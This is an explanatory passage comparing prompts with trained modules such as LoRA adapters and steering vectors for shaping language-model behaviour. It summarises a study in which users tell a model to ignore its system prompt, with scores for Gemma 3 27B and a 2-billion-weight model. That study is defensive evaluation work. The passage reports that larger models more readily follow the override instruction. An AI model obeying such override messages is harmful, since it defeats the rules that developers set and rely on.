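Long prompts are a reason to consider modules. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built from instructions for AI agents, has prompts that average 1,723 words and about 12 conditions, and it found that models rarely followed very long prompts perfectly. A trained vector can replace a whole instruction and take up only one position in the input. Splitting the task into several shorter prompts is another solution, and it needs no training.

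The number of users matters mainly because it affects how much requests differ. If millions of requests need the same tone, a merged LoRA module avoids processing the same instructions each time, and the training compute per request is small. Prompts let users who each want a different combination of conditions share one unmodified model.

Modules have a clearer advantage when users may try to override a condition later in the conversation. The developer's and user's instructions are both text, and the model may follow the wrong one. A steering vector acts on the hidden states whatever the user writes. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules about what to avoid, using messages that told the model to ignore its system prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, the vector scored 0.73 out of 2 and the system prompt scored 0.28. On the 2-billion-weight model, the scores were almost equal, at 0.81 for the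 vector (using the better of two layers) and 0.77 for the system prompt. The larger models were better at following instructions, including the instruction to ignore the rules.

The vector's score of 0.73 is still low, and prompts suppressed unwanted concepts better than vectors did in a separate test without such attacks. A developer who expects such attacks could use both a prompt and a vector, but would need to test the combination on the kinds of messages users are likely to send.
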